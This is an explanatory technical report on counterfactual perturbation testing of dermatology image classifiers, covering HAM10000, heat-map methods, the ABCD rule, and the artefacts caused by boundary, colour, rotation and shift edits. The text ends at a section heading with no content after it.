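# Counterfactual perturbation testing of medical image classifiers

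## What the test asks and the background it needs

Counterfactual perturbation testing shows which features of a medical image a classifier responds to. The tester gradually changes one feature of an image, runs the classifier on each changed copy and records how the output changes. The tester doesn't need to see the classifier's inner workings. Most of the evidence on the method comes from dermatology, particularly from tests of classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless moles.

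In 2021 Stieler, Rabe and Bauer, in *Towards Domain-Specific Explainable AI*, ran a neural network on a photograph of a melanoma, and the network returned a melanoma probability of 0.972. That was the right answer, but the number alone gives a dermatologist no reason for it. Melanomas often contain several colours. Would the probability have dropped if the same lesion, with the same outline in the same place, had been one even brown? Somebody can recolour the lesion, run the network again and see. (In this case the probability did drop.)

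### The classifier and its output

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs match the labels on a set of example images. A network can learn a rule about colour that nobody programmed and that testers cannot easily find by inspecting the weights. This report uses "black-box classifier" in a narrower sense, to mean one where the tester sees only the input images and the output probabilities. A hospital that has bought a finished product usually has only this access.

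A decision threshold turns a probability into a diagnosis. With two classes the threshold is usually 0.5, which selects the more probable class. A clinic that fears a missed melanoma more than an unnecessary excision might set the threshold for melanoma lower. If an edit to the image moves the probability across the threshold, the predicted class changes, or flips. An output of 0.972 means that about 97 in 100 such lesions are melanomas only if the classifier is well calibrated, which has to be checked separately on real cases.

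Changes in probability are hard to compare because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. The logit corrects for this by taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 0 at a probability of one half. A fall from 0.972 to 0.900 and a fall from 0.572 to 0.500 are both falls of 0.072 in probability, but on the logit scale the first is 1.35 and the second is 0.29. A classifier that is initially very confident can therefore respond strongly to an edit even when its probability changes little.

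### Lesions, dermoscopy and the image collections

A nevus, or mole, is a benign growth of melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment. Melanoma is a malignant growth of the same cells, and early surgery can cure it. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, describe nevi as usually symmetric in colour and structure, and melanomas as usually, "albeit not always", chaotic.

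Dermatologists look at both through a dermatoscope, a hand-held, lit magnifier that enlarges the skin about ten times. Oil or disinfectant on the skin makes its outermost layer more translucent, revealing more colours and the structures below the surface. Madooei and Drew (2016) explain in *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* that melanin, a black pigment, looks black near the surface, brown a little lower, and grey to blue in the deeper skin. Benign lesions usually have one or two colours, while melanomas frequently have three or more. Colour therefore has a known diagnostic meaning, which makes it a good feature to test.

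Most of these experiments use images from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic pictures from Vienna and Queensland. It covers seven kinds of lesion, with 6,705 pictures of nevi and 1,113 of melanomas. On those two classes, a program that labeled every picture "nevus" would be right 86% of the time, so accuracy alone means little. Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis for 53.3% of the collection, and the other labels are based on follow-up, expert consensus or examination with a special microscope. Some lesions appear in several pictures, so anyone who divides the collection into training and test sets has to keep all pictures of a lesion in the same set.

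In HAM10000, a single digital camera system in Vienna supplied 3,720 of the nevi and only 24 of the melanomas. The Queensland practice supplied 803 nevi and 342 melanomas, from patients whose skin typically shows severe sun damage. Lighting, camera and surrounding skin therefore correlate with the diagnosis, though they are not part of the lesion, and a network could use any of them to classify the images.

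HAM10000 is available through the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which is why its image names begin with "ISIC". The archive now holds more than 500,000 public images. ISIC has run yearly competitions for computer scientists since 2016, and by its account the leading algorithms were consistently outperforming clinicians in comparative studies by 2018. Classifiers have thus scored well on test images for years, but good scores alone don't show what those scores depend on.

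### What a heat map leaves open

The usual way to explain a single prediction is with a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that influenced the result. Stieler and colleagues tried three methods of making heat maps before turning to their own method.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME cuts the picture into superpixels, small patches of similar pixels, and makes many copies in which a random selection of the patches is grey. It runs the classifier on all the copies and fits a linear model to the outputs, g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. A large positive weight wᵢ means that showing patch i raised the probability. The map is made by laying the weights over the picture. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that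 with enough copies the weights settle around values that depend only on the classifier and the image, so they are not just sampling noise.

RISE does without patches and without the linear model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by random masks with soft edges, which dim some areas and leave others visible. The importance of a pixel λ is the average output over all masks that leave it visible:

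S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here I is the image, M is the mask, f is the classifier's output for the class in question, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In practice, a program samples a set of masks and adds them up, weighting each by the classifier's output for the masked image.

Grad-CAM makes a heat map from values inside the network. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns a picture into a stack of small grids, each of which records how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) average the gradient of the class score over all positions in each grid Aₖ of the last convolutional layer. This average is the grid's weight αₖ. The heat map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values in the sum set to zero. This is much quicker than running hundreds of masked copies, but the map is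 coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in one widely used network. A tester with a black-box classifier cannot make the map, because they have no access to the gradients.

All of these maps show where in an image the classifier is responding, and sometimes location is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing the explanations and 25 did afterwards, while the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. A map can separate snow from the animal because they occupy different parts of a photograph. But a lesion's colour, its texture and much of its edge occupy the same pixels. If the map highlights the lesion, the classifier may be responding to any of these properties, or to the lesion's size.

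Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of visible and greyed-out patches can explain the label, because the tone is everywhere in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge similarly that a map can correctly mark a cat and still leave unclear why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, makes the objection most bluntly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), using a photograph of a husky for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks much the same as the map for "transverse flute".

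Heat maps can also highlight the wrong part of an image. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight heat-map methods on medical images with a series of checks, and each method failed at least one. One check scrambles the network's weights, which should change a faithful map. Five of the eight methods failed this check on one dataset, and two failed it on another.

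Stieler and colleagues found that their network correctly classified a nevus, ISIC_0024364, with a probability of 0.999, but the maps marked the surrounding skin as important and left out the nevus itself. They call this a "fatal correlation" and conclude that the nevus contributed nothing. The network may have used the skin because skin and camera correlate with the diagnosis in HAM10000. Or it may have checked the lesion for signs of melanoma and classified it as a nevus because it found none. Hiding the lesion would then change little, so the maps could leave it out even though the network was using the right part of the image. The maps can't distinguish between these explanations, but editing the image might, for example by recolouring the skin and leaving the lesion alone, or by adding melanoma-like colours to the lesion and leaving the skin alone.

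Rudin recommends building models that people can read directly, rather than trying to explain opaque ones, in high-stakes settings. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) disagree, arguing that explanations made after the fact are useful even though they are no "silver bullet". Perturbation testing is one way to produce such explanations, but it offers less than most because it shows only what happened to the classifier's output when a particular feature changed.

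### The ABCD rule

To test a feature, the tester has to know which way changing it should shift the diagnosis. Stieler and colleagues took their features from the ABCD rule of dermoscopy, a scoring system that dermatologists use after establishing that a lesion consists of melanocytes. *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy* (Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues, 1994) sets out the rule as follows.

| Criterion | What the dermatologist counts | Points | Weight | Largest contribution |
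|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, asymmetry | axes (of two at right angles) across which colour or structure differs | 0–2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| B, border | eighths of the rim where the pigment pattern ends abruptly | 0–8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C, colour | colours present, out of white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black | 1–6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| D, dermoscopic structures | structures present, out of network, homogeneous areas, dots, globules and streaks | 1–5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

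The total score is 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D, which ranges from 1.0 to 8.9. A lesion counts as benign if it scores below 4.75 and as melanoma if it scores above 5.45. Scores in between are suspicious, and Nachbar and colleagues had those lesions removed. A better-known rule for the naked eye uses the same letters, but with B for an irregular outline and D for diameter (Altmeyer, *Abcd rule*).

In the 1994 study, 64 of 69 melanomas scored above 5.45, and 93 of 103 nevi scored below. The five missed melanomas all fell in the suspicious band. Stieler and colleagues give the rule's sensitivity as about 84% and its specificity as about 83.5%, but Nachbar's paper reports those figures for diagnosis without the rule. With the rule, they were 92.8% and 91.2%. Later results were less favorable. Lorentzen (1999) reported fewer melanomas found with the rule, and 40 observers who judged the same lesions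 for the Consensus Net Meeting on Dermoscopy showed only fair to good agreement. The rule is a reasonable guide to what clinicians look for, but it does not define melanoma.

A hypothetical lesion is asymmetric across both axes (A = 2), and its pigment stops abruptly in three of the eight segments (B = 3). It has light brown, dark brown, black and blue-grey areas (C = 4), and it contains a network, dots and globules (D = 3). Its score is 2.6 + 0.3 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 6.4, well into the range for melanoma.

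If an edit makes the lesion one even brown, C drops from 4 to 1 and the score to 4.9, which is still suspicious. But dermatologists judge asymmetry partly by colour. If the lesion was asymmetric across one of its axes only because a dark area lay to one side, the edit also removes that asymmetry, so A drops to 1 and the score to 3.6, which is benign. Stieler and colleagues chose the rule partly because its four criteria can be scored, and so in their view studied, independently. But the features overlap in the image, so an edit meant for one can alter another.

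The rule also gives its criteria different weights. Softening every abrupt edge of the same lesion would lower the score only from 6.4 to 6.1. Nachbar and colleagues show a benign nevus whose pigment ends abruptly in all eight segments, yet its total score is just 3.3. Stieler and colleagues tested border and colour, which have the smallest and largest possible contributions to the score among the four criteria. A classifier that follows the rule should therefore not be expected to respond equally to the two.

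### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. In work on classifiers, the word refers to two procedures that are easy to confuse.

In one of them, the tester fixes the outcome and searches for the change, looking for the image x′ closest to the original x that the classifier assigns to a different class. Ribeiro and colleagues used a similar but simpler method as a baseline for text, removing the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed. The search produces an altered input and a statement of the form "the answer would have been nevus if these parts had looked like this". The change may mean nothing to a doctor, because the smallest change to an image that flips a prediction is often a pattern of pixel noise too faint to see.

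The other procedure, used in counterfactual perturbation testing, fixes the change and measures the outcome. For example, the tester evens out the colour to a chosen degree s and computes f(xₛ) − f(x), the output for the edited image minus the output for the original. The prediction may or may not flip. Even a difference of zero is informative, because it means that this classifier did not respond to this edit on this image. The test measures only how the classifier responds to an edited image, not how the patient's lesion would have behaved with less pigment.

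The logic of the test fits in two lines:

- Changing a relevant dimension should move the output in a direction stated beforehand.
- Changing an irrelevant dimension should leave the output where it was.

A dimension is one feature changed on its own, and it is relevant if clinicians use it for diagnosis. Stieler and colleagues used boundary and colour as relevant dimensions, and rotation and shift as irrelevant ones. They measured each change on a scale from −1 to 1, with the original image at 0 and positive values meant to make the lesion look more like melanoma. The melanoma probability should increase along the scale for boundary and colour, and stay flat for rotation and shift.

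It is easy to get the expected direction wrong when stating it beforehand. Under the ABCD rule, an abrupt edge counts towards melanoma, but Stieler and colleagues treated a blurred edge as a change towards melanoma and a sharp one as a change towards nevus. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would therefore fail their boundary test.

They cite Fong and Vedaldi for the irrelevant dimensions. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) finds the parts of an image that most affect the output by editing the image. The irrelevant dimensions, rotation and shift, serve as a control. A mole has no right way up, and a doctor may hold the dermatoscope at any angle, so rotating the image should not change the diagnosis. If rotation changes the probability as much as removing the colours does, the response to colour is weak evidence that the classifier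 uses colour.

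## Changing the boundary and colour of a lesion

Boundary and colour edits both start from a lesion mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the lesion. Masks exist for the HAM10000 images, and Stieler and colleagues gave their program both the photographs and the masks so that the edits would stay on the lesion. They made the edits with scikit-image, an image-processing library, and produced 50 altered versions of each lesion in each direction along each dimension.

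### The four edits

To make the boundary look more like that of a nevus, the program draws a sharp line around the lesion, within the strip of image along the edge of the mask. The line has the average colour of the surrounding areas, so it doesn't introduce a new colour. A rim that used to fade into the skin now stops at the line.

To move the boundary towards melanoma, the program applies a Gaussian blur to the same strip. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at horizontal distance x and vertical distance y gets the weight

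G(x, y) = (1/2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the blur. If a lesion ended in a clean step from brown to pink, a blur with σ = 5 pixels would spread nearly all of that step over about 20 pixels.

For colour, the edit towards nevus covers everything inside the mask with a single transparent tint. The usual way to do this is to mix each pixel value p with the tint c:

p′ = (1 − α)p + αc

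Here α is the opacity, from 0 (no tint) to 1 (solid colour). All the lesion's colours move towards c, but a dark dot remains darker than the area around it, so structures stay visible. The tint stops at the edge of the mask, whereas a colour cast from the lighting covers the whole photograph.

The colour edit towards melanoma scatters transparent patches of random size over the lesion, each in a random, plausible shade of brown. Because the placement is also random, two images with the same perturbation strength can have patches in different places.

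Stieler and colleagues give no values for the line width, blur width, opacity or number of patches, and they don't explain how these settings relate to the scale from −1 to 1. Anyone repeating the test therefore has to choose their own settings. The scale orders the images within one dimension, but a strength of 0.5 for colour can't be compared with 0.5 for boundary.

They concede that the edited images "may look artificial to a human", but reply that they intend to exaggerate the feature. That reply is reasonable for a human viewer, who can ignore the artificial look, but weaker for a classifier, because no photograph in the training set had a line drawn around the lesion. A change in the output could therefore be caused by the unfamiliar line rather than by a sharper boundary.

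### Which way the boundary should count

The boundary edit by Stieler and colleagues treats a sharp border as benign, but the ABCD rule of dermoscopy counts it towards melanoma. The online tutorial of the Consensus Net Meeting on Dermoscopy gives a point to each eighth of the rim with a "sharp, abrupt cut-off of pigment pattern at the periphery", and no point where the cut-off is "gradual, indistinct". Stieler and colleagues define the criterion in the same way in their own paper, as "abrupt truncation of the pigment pattern at the border".

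The mix-up is common because popular versions of the rule describe a suspicious border quite differently. Jaworek-Korjakowska (2015), in *Novel Method for Border Irregularity Assessment in Dermoscopic Color Images*, calls "ragged, notched, or blurred edges" very suspicious, but in the next sentence defines irregularity as a sharp, abrupt cut-off. Mevorach, Farcomeni and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Skin Lesions' Diagnoses*, tell the examiner to look for "irregular, poorly defined, or jagged borders" but award the point for an abrupt cutoff.

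These definitions conflate the shape of the outline, which can be smooth or jagged, with the transition from pigment to skin, which can be abrupt or gradual. A perfectly round lesion, for example, can still fade gradually into the skin. The 2021 edits change only the transition, whereas some computer versions of the rule measure only the outline. *Melanoma and Nevus Skin Lesion Classification Using Handcraft and Deep Learning Feature Fusion* (Almaraz-Damian, Ponomaryov and colleagues, 2020) states the border criterion as abrupt segments, but its shape measurements are quantities such as area, perimeter and circularity (4π · area / perimeter²). Sharpening or blurring the rim does not change the circularity of a fixed mask. A classifier that relied heavily on the border, but only on the shape of its outline, could therefore produce a flat boundary curve.

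Some evidence supports the direction that Stieler and colleagues chose. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) points out that poorly defined boundaries in medical images are often associated with malignancy, and finds that people outlining skin lesions by hand agree less when the lesion is malignant. But annotators can also disagree for reasons other than a blurred edge, such as a complicated outline or different drawing habits.

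The most direct evidence comes from *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues, 2003), the report of the Consensus Net Meeting, which includes 85 melanocytic lesions that at least 30 of 40 experienced dermoscopists had scored. The odds of melanoma were lower than average for lesions with zero to two abrupt segments (odds ratio 0.5) and clearly higher for those with three to five (2.6). With six to eight abrupt segments, the odds ratio was 0.9, which is statistically indistinguishable from no association. A sharp edge is therefore suspicious only when it covers part of the border. DermNet's *dermoscopic features* (2008), a teaching page for clinicians, similarly calls sharp demarcation in a small segment typical of melanoma and says that fading borders often occur in atypical nevi. It also describes an irregular outline as "not very useful" for early diagnosis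 under the dermatoscope.

Each reading leads to a different expected curve. The table shows this for the hypothetical lesion that scored 6.4 under the ABCD rule, whose pigment ends abruptly in three of its eight segments. The row for Argenziano and colleagues gives likelihood ratios. Each ratio is the share of judgements on melanomas that fell in a given range of border scores, divided by the same share for other lesions.

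| Reading of the border | Sharp all round (−1) | Original (0) | Blurred all round (+1) | Expected melanoma curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stieler and colleagues | least suspicious | in between | most suspicious | rises |
| ABCD rule, total score | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.1 | falls |
| Argenziano and colleagues, likelihood ratio | 0.96 | 2.0 | 0.70 | peaks at the original |
| Outline shape only | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | flat |

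For dermoscopic images, the rising curve has the weakest support of the first three. A falling curve or a peak in the middle would not be evidence that a classifier had learned something medically wrong. The edit also changes the whole rim at once, so it cannot test the most interesting prediction. A tester could instead start from a lesion that fades out along its whole edge and sharpen one segment at a time. The ABCD rule predicts a steady rise of 0.1 points per segment, while the expert judgements suggest that the probability should rise for the first few segments and fall as the sharp edge closes around the lesion.

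### How large an effect the rule predicts

Border can add at most 0.8 points to the ABCD score, whereas going from one colour to six adds 2.5. In the 1994 study by Nachbar and colleagues, melanomas scored 6.79 on average and nevi 4.27, a gap of 2.52. The full range of colour is about as large as that gap, and the full range of border is about a third of it. One melanoma illustrated in the study has no abrupt border segment and still scores 7.6, mostly because it contains all six colours and is asymmetric across both axes. *ABCD rule* (2017), which Michael Kunz wrote with the rule's inventor, Wilhelm Stolz, singles out symmetry, the number of colours and the number of structures, but not border, as extremely important for telling melanoma from nevi.

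ABCD points are not probabilities, so these numbers don't measure how far a classifier's output should move. The judgements collected by Argenziano and colleagues allow a rough conversion to logits. Between the least and the most suspicious range of border scores, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.70 to 2.0, a difference of ln(2.0/0.70) ≈ 1.1 logits. Between one or two colours and five or six, it rises from 0.21 to 3.75, or about 2.9 logits. Colour therefore has between two and three times as much weight as border in these data, close to the ratio of 3.1 in the rule. Lesions with many colours also tend to have other features of melanoma, which contribute to the figure of 2.9, so an edit to colour alone should have a smaller effect. The conversion is also limited because the lesions were all doubtful cases that surgeons had removed.

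The four edits don't cover these full ranges either. Brown patches can add only light brown and dark brown, two of the six colours in the rule. Many lesions already have both, so even a large number of patches adds nothing to their colour score.

The Consensus Net Meeting tutorial includes a Clark nevus, a type of benign mole, that scores 2.0. It is symmetric, fades out all round, is light and dark brown, and contains a network and dots. The next table compares how each edit would change the scores of this mole and the hypothetical four-coloured lesion if it changed only the intended criterion.

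| Edit | Hypothetical lesion (6.4 points) | Clark nevus (2.0 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge all round | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Blurred edge all round | −0.3 | 0 |
| One even colour | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Brown patches | 0 | 0 |

For the first lesion, the rule predicts a larger response to colour than to boundary, and all of it on the side towards nevus. For the Clark nevus, it predicts a larger response to boundary. Equal slopes would therefore be strange in either case. So would straight lines, because a criterion already at its minimum or maximum can move in only one direction. The expected sizes depend on the lesion in the photograph, so somebody has to score it before the test. Stieler and colleagues didn't do this, and they list comparing the classifier's responses with the true ABCD scores as future research.

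The same tutorial shows a second Clark nevus that is also symmetric, with two kinds of structure and the same two browns, but its edge is abrupt in all eight segments. It scores 2.8, which is still clearly benign. If sharpening the rim of a nevus like the first one made a classifier give it a high probability of melanoma, the classifier would be right to raise the probability but would raise it much more than the rule justifies.

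### When an edit changes more than one feature

Each of the four edits changes at least one feature besides the one it is meant to change. This side effect, called cross-talk, can be larger than the intended change when the edits are made by hand.

Brown patches are the worst case because they can also change a lesion's scores for asymmetry and dermoscopic structures. Asymmetry under the ABCD rule depends partly on colour, so patches in random places will usually make a symmetric lesion asymmetric. A small round patch resembles a globule, and a single globule is enough to score a point for globules. A large, fairly opaque patch resembles a structureless area, which counts once it covers more than 10% of the lesion.

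Suppose the patches have all these effects on the Clark nevus with 2.0 points. Asymmetry across both axes adds 2.6 points and the two apparent structures add 1.0, while the colour score stays the same because both browns were already there. The total is 5.6, which is in the range for melanoma. A classifier that followed the rule exactly would call the edited image a melanoma, and the prediction curve would be labelled "colour", although none of the increase came from colour.

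Mirroring every patch across both axes of a symmetric lesion would help, because the lesion would stay symmetric. The tester can run the classifier on that image, then move the same patches to one side and run it again. The two images contain nearly the same colours in the same amounts, so most of the difference between the outputs comes from the arrangement. However, the mirrored patches can still look like structures.

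The choice of brown is a separate limitation. Madooei and Drew note that red, white and blue-grey suggest melanoma more strongly than different shades of brown do. A classifier could depend heavily on blue-grey areas and barely respond to the 2021 patches. Adding the missing colours takes more than changing the palette, because each has a cause in the skin. Kunz and Stolz associate white with regression, where part of the lesion has disappeared, and red with inflammation or new blood vessels, whose shape a flat red patch would not reproduce.

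An even tint has the opposite problem, because it fades the structures along with the colours. For example, if a dot with a brightness of 60, on a scale from 0 to 255, is surrounded by pixels at 140, a tint of brightness 120 at half opacity changes these values to 90 and 130, so the contrast drops from 80 to 40. At an opacity of 0.8, it drops to 16. A tint strong enough to hide the original colours therefore also erases the dots and the network. Changing only the hue and keeping the brightness of every pixel would preserve the structures, but it would leave much of the colour variation in place, because light brown, dark brown and black differ mainly in brightness.

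Blurring the rim removes texture as well as sharpness. If a pigment network near the edge has lines every 10 pixels, a Gaussian blur with σ = 5 leaves less than 1% of its contrast. Almaraz-Damian and colleagues use this effect to suppress hairs and marks before analysing an image. In the Consensus Net Meeting data, an atypical pigment network had an odds ratio of 9.0 for melanoma. A tester who blurs the rim to make a lesion look more like melanoma could therefore remove one of the best signs of it.

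Texture along the rim can be enough on its own to support a diagnosis. Kaya, Bayraktar and colleagues (2016), in *Abrupt skin lesion border cutoff measurement for malignancy detection in dermoscopy images*, measured how uniform the pigment pattern was along a series of contours just inside the edge. On 100 images, 31 of them melanomas, this identified malignant lesions with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.96. The sample is small, but it shows that a network could learn to use the texture that blurring the rim smooths out. Blurring a strip of the same width in the middle of the lesion can test for this. If the output changes as much as it did for the rim, the classifier is probably responding to lost texture and not to the boundary.

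All four edits also depend on the mask. If it is too small, the program draws the boundary line through the pigment, and the tint leaves a ring of the original colours around the lesion. If it is too large, the blur smooths bare skin and patches appear outside the lesion. *IMA++* (2025) describes a collection of skin lesion images with several masks each. It reports that expert dermatologists tend to draw tighter outlines, and raises the open question of how such differences affect ABCD scores.

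The lower agreement on malignant lesions means that masks are probably least reliable on melanomas, so a difference between the curves for melanomas and nevi could come from misplaced edits. Repeating the test with a second person's mask, or with the original mask grown and shrunk by a few pixels, would show how much the curve depends on the outline.

Even perfect editing would leave some overlap between features, because the features overlap in real skin. Nachbar and colleagues observe that scratching a mole can alter its symmetry, colours and structures together.

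### Asymmetry, structures and the trouble with border labels

Stieler and colleagues left asymmetry and dermoscopic structures to future work. Boundary and colour together account for 3.3 of the 7.9 points between the lowest and highest possible ABCD scores, so more than half of the rule remained untested. Asymmetry is the most serious omission because, as Madooei and Drew report from the original work on the rule, 96% of melanomas were asymmetric across both axes, compared with 24% of benign lesions.

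Editing asymmetry is difficult because it has no single location in the image. Stretching or denting the outline also changes the lesion's border and size, and moving pigment to one side changes where the structures are. There is also no agreed scale for the edit to follow. Ali, Li and O'Shea (2020), in *Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry, color variegation*, note that there is no consensus on how uneven a lesion must be to count as asymmetric, and that dermatologists disagree on about 5–10% of cases. Their program judges only shape asymmetry, with 80% accuracy. Stieler and colleagues point to this work as a way to extract the missing features, but being able to measure asymmetry isn't enough to increase it while keeping everything else the same.

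Structures are difficult to edit for different reasons. To add a pigment network, a program would have to draw a convincing mesh that fits the surrounding skin. The score also increases in steps, so it is a poor match for an edit whose strength increases smoothly. For example, dots count only when there are more than two, so a third dot adds half a point and a fourth adds nothing. A generative network can draw more realistic changes than a hand-written program, but it may also change other features.

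Even for the border, where an edit is easy to make, it is hard to establish that a classifier has learned the clinical feature. Kotla, Rajasekaran and Rana (2025), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Skin Lesion Classification*, trained a network on HAM10000 to output a diagnosis together with scores for asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. HAM10000 has no such scores, so they computed training labels from the images. Their border label was

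B = 0.5 · B_shape + 0.5 · (1 − B_grad)

B_shape measures how jagged the outline is, and B_grad measures how steeply the brightness changes across the edge, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A blurred edge raises B, as in the 2021 edits and contrary to the ABCD rule of dermoscopy. The formula also gives the same label, 0.5, to a smooth, round lesion with a completely blurred edge and an extremely jagged one with a perfectly sharp edge. Poor lighting can change the label too, by making part of the edge fade into the skin.

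The network's overall diagnostic accuracy was 89%. Its scores for asymmetry, colour and diameter followed their labels closely, but its border scores showed no strong relationship to the border labels. When Kotla and colleagues moved the network's internal representation of a lesion step by step towards melanoma, the other three scores rose smoothly while the border score stayed near zero. They attribute the border result to noisy labels, which were computed by simple rules from the lesion masks, and recommend getting better labels from dermatologists or improved segmentation.

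Labels from dermatologists would settle which definition of the border the network is supposed to learn, but they would still be noisy. Argenziano and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between observers was 0.22 for the border score, 0.35 for colour and 0.41 for asymmetry. When the same observers rescored 20 lesions, kappa with their own earlier border scores was 0.62. Individual dermatologists thus apply the criterion fairly consistently, but somewhat differently from one another, so a usable border label would have to average several dermatologists' scores for each lesion.

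## Rotating, shifting and relighting the image

Rotating or shifting an image is a fair control only if the result still looks like a photograph of the same lesion, with none of it cut off. The editing program usually has to fill in areas the original image didn't cover, and the classifier may respond to those areas.

### How a program turns or moves an image

The program works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it calculates which point of the old image belongs there. If x and y are distances from the centre and the image turns by an angle θ, the new pixel at (x′, y′) takes its value from the old image at

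x = x′ cos θ + y′ sin θ

y = −x′ sin θ + y′ cos θ

For a shift of d pixels to the right, the formula is simply x = x′ − d, with y unchanged.

After a rotation, the calculated point rarely falls exactly on an old pixel, so the program interpolates. If the point lies a fraction a of the way to the next column and a fraction b of the way to the next row, the new value is a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels:

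p = (1 − a)(1 − b)p₀₀ + a(1 − b)p₁₀ + (1 − a)b p₀₁ + ab p₁₁

Averaging blurs the image slightly. Where a new pixel falls halfway between two columns, alternating light and dark lines one pixel wide merge into an even grey, but a pigment network with lines every 10 pixels keeps 95% of its contrast. Interpolation therefore has little effect on the structures dermatologists look at, though it can remove fine grain that a classifier might have learned to use. Shifting the image by a whole number of pixels avoids this blur because it needs no interpolation.

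Some of the calculated points lie outside the original image. The program can fill the corresponding pixels with black, repeat the outermost pixels, or mirror the image across its edge. Mirroring looks the most natural because it produces skin of the right colour and texture, although a hair that crosses the original edge forms a V.

The size of the gap follows from geometry. When a square turns by 45 degrees, the part that still overlaps its old frame is a regular octagon with an area of 2(√2 − 1), or about 83% of the frame. The remaining 17% consists of four triangles in the corners, which the program has to fill. For any angle between 0 and 90 degrees, the missing share is

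m(θ) = 2 sin θ cos θ / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)²

| Angle | Share of the frame to fill |
|---|---|
| 5° | 4.0% |
| 10° | 7.3% |
| 20° | 12.3% |
| 30° | 15.5% |
| 45° | 17.2% |

Rotating a square image leaves empty corners, which grow quickly, then shrink and disappear at 90 degrees. A classifier that responds to the fill in these corners will therefore have a rotation curve with four humps, at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. If the output changes at those angles but returns to its starting value at every quarter turn, the fill is a more likely cause than the lesion's orientation.

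Rotating an image about its centre never cuts off a lesion that fits inside the largest circle in the frame, but filling the empty corners by mirroring can duplicate parts of the lesion. After a 45-degree rotation, each corner shows a reflection of the area near the middle of an original edge, extending to within about 29% of the image width from the centre. Parts of a round, centred lesion wider than 59% of the image will therefore also appear in all four corners.

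Some dermoscopic photographs have dark corners because the lens is round. Rotating such an image by 45 degrees moves the dark corners out of the frame and puts mirrored skin in their place, which makes the picture look as though it came from a different camera or zoom setting. In HAM10000 the camera correlates with the diagnosis, so this change alone could alter the classifier's output.

Shifting the image does more damage than rotating it. Suppose a centred lesion takes up 60% of the image width, with a 20% margin on each side. A shift of 30% to the right pushes part of the lesion, 10% of the image wide, out of the frame, and mirroring adds a slice of the same width at the left edge. The classifier now receives an incomplete lesion and part of a second one, and the ABCD score may really have changed. If the shift is no larger than the margin, the lesion stays whole and is not duplicated.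 Even then, a shift of 10% both sideways and downwards replaces 19% of the frame, slightly more than a 45-degree turn does.

Testers who have larger photographs can avoid filling in blank edges by moving or turning a cropping window inside the photograph. A centred square window can turn to any angle if its sides are at most 71% as long as the original's, which discards at least half of the area. The unedited baseline has to use the same window size, or the test would change the zoom as well as the angle.

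If no larger photograph exists, the tester can measure the effect of the artefacts by rotating the image 20 degrees and then rotating it back. This restores the lesion's original orientation, but the image has been interpolated twice and parts of its corners have been filled with invented pixels. Any difference between the classifier's outputs for this image and the original therefore comes from the editing.

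### Quarter turns and flips

A square image can turn by 90, 180 or 270 degrees without interpolation or filling, since every pixel moves to a position that another pixel has left. The same is true of mirror images. Together with the original, this gives eight versions that contain exactly the same pixels. (A photograph in the common 4:3 format has to be cropped to a square beforehand. Otherwise a quarter turn leaves a quarter of the frame empty.)

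These eight versions are the cleanest test of orientation, and some networks still fail it. In *How to Enhance Classification Results of the Trained Models*, Milczarski and Borowski (2026) ran a network that judges whether a lesion is symmetric across two axes, one axis or neither. A half turn cannot change the number of axes, but for one lesion it raised the probability of "neither" from 0.013 to 0.942, a difference of 7.1 logits. Across the eight versions, the network favored one axis five times and neither axis three times. Milczarski and Borowski picked this lesion to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how common such cases are, and the network judged only symmetry, not the diagnosis. The example does show that the filling cannot fully explain why outputs change with orientation.

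Eight versions are too few for a smooth curve, but they are useful as reference points on one. If the output varies as much among the eight clean versions as it does at the angles in between, the classifier is sensitive to orientation itself.

### Why networks respond to angle and position

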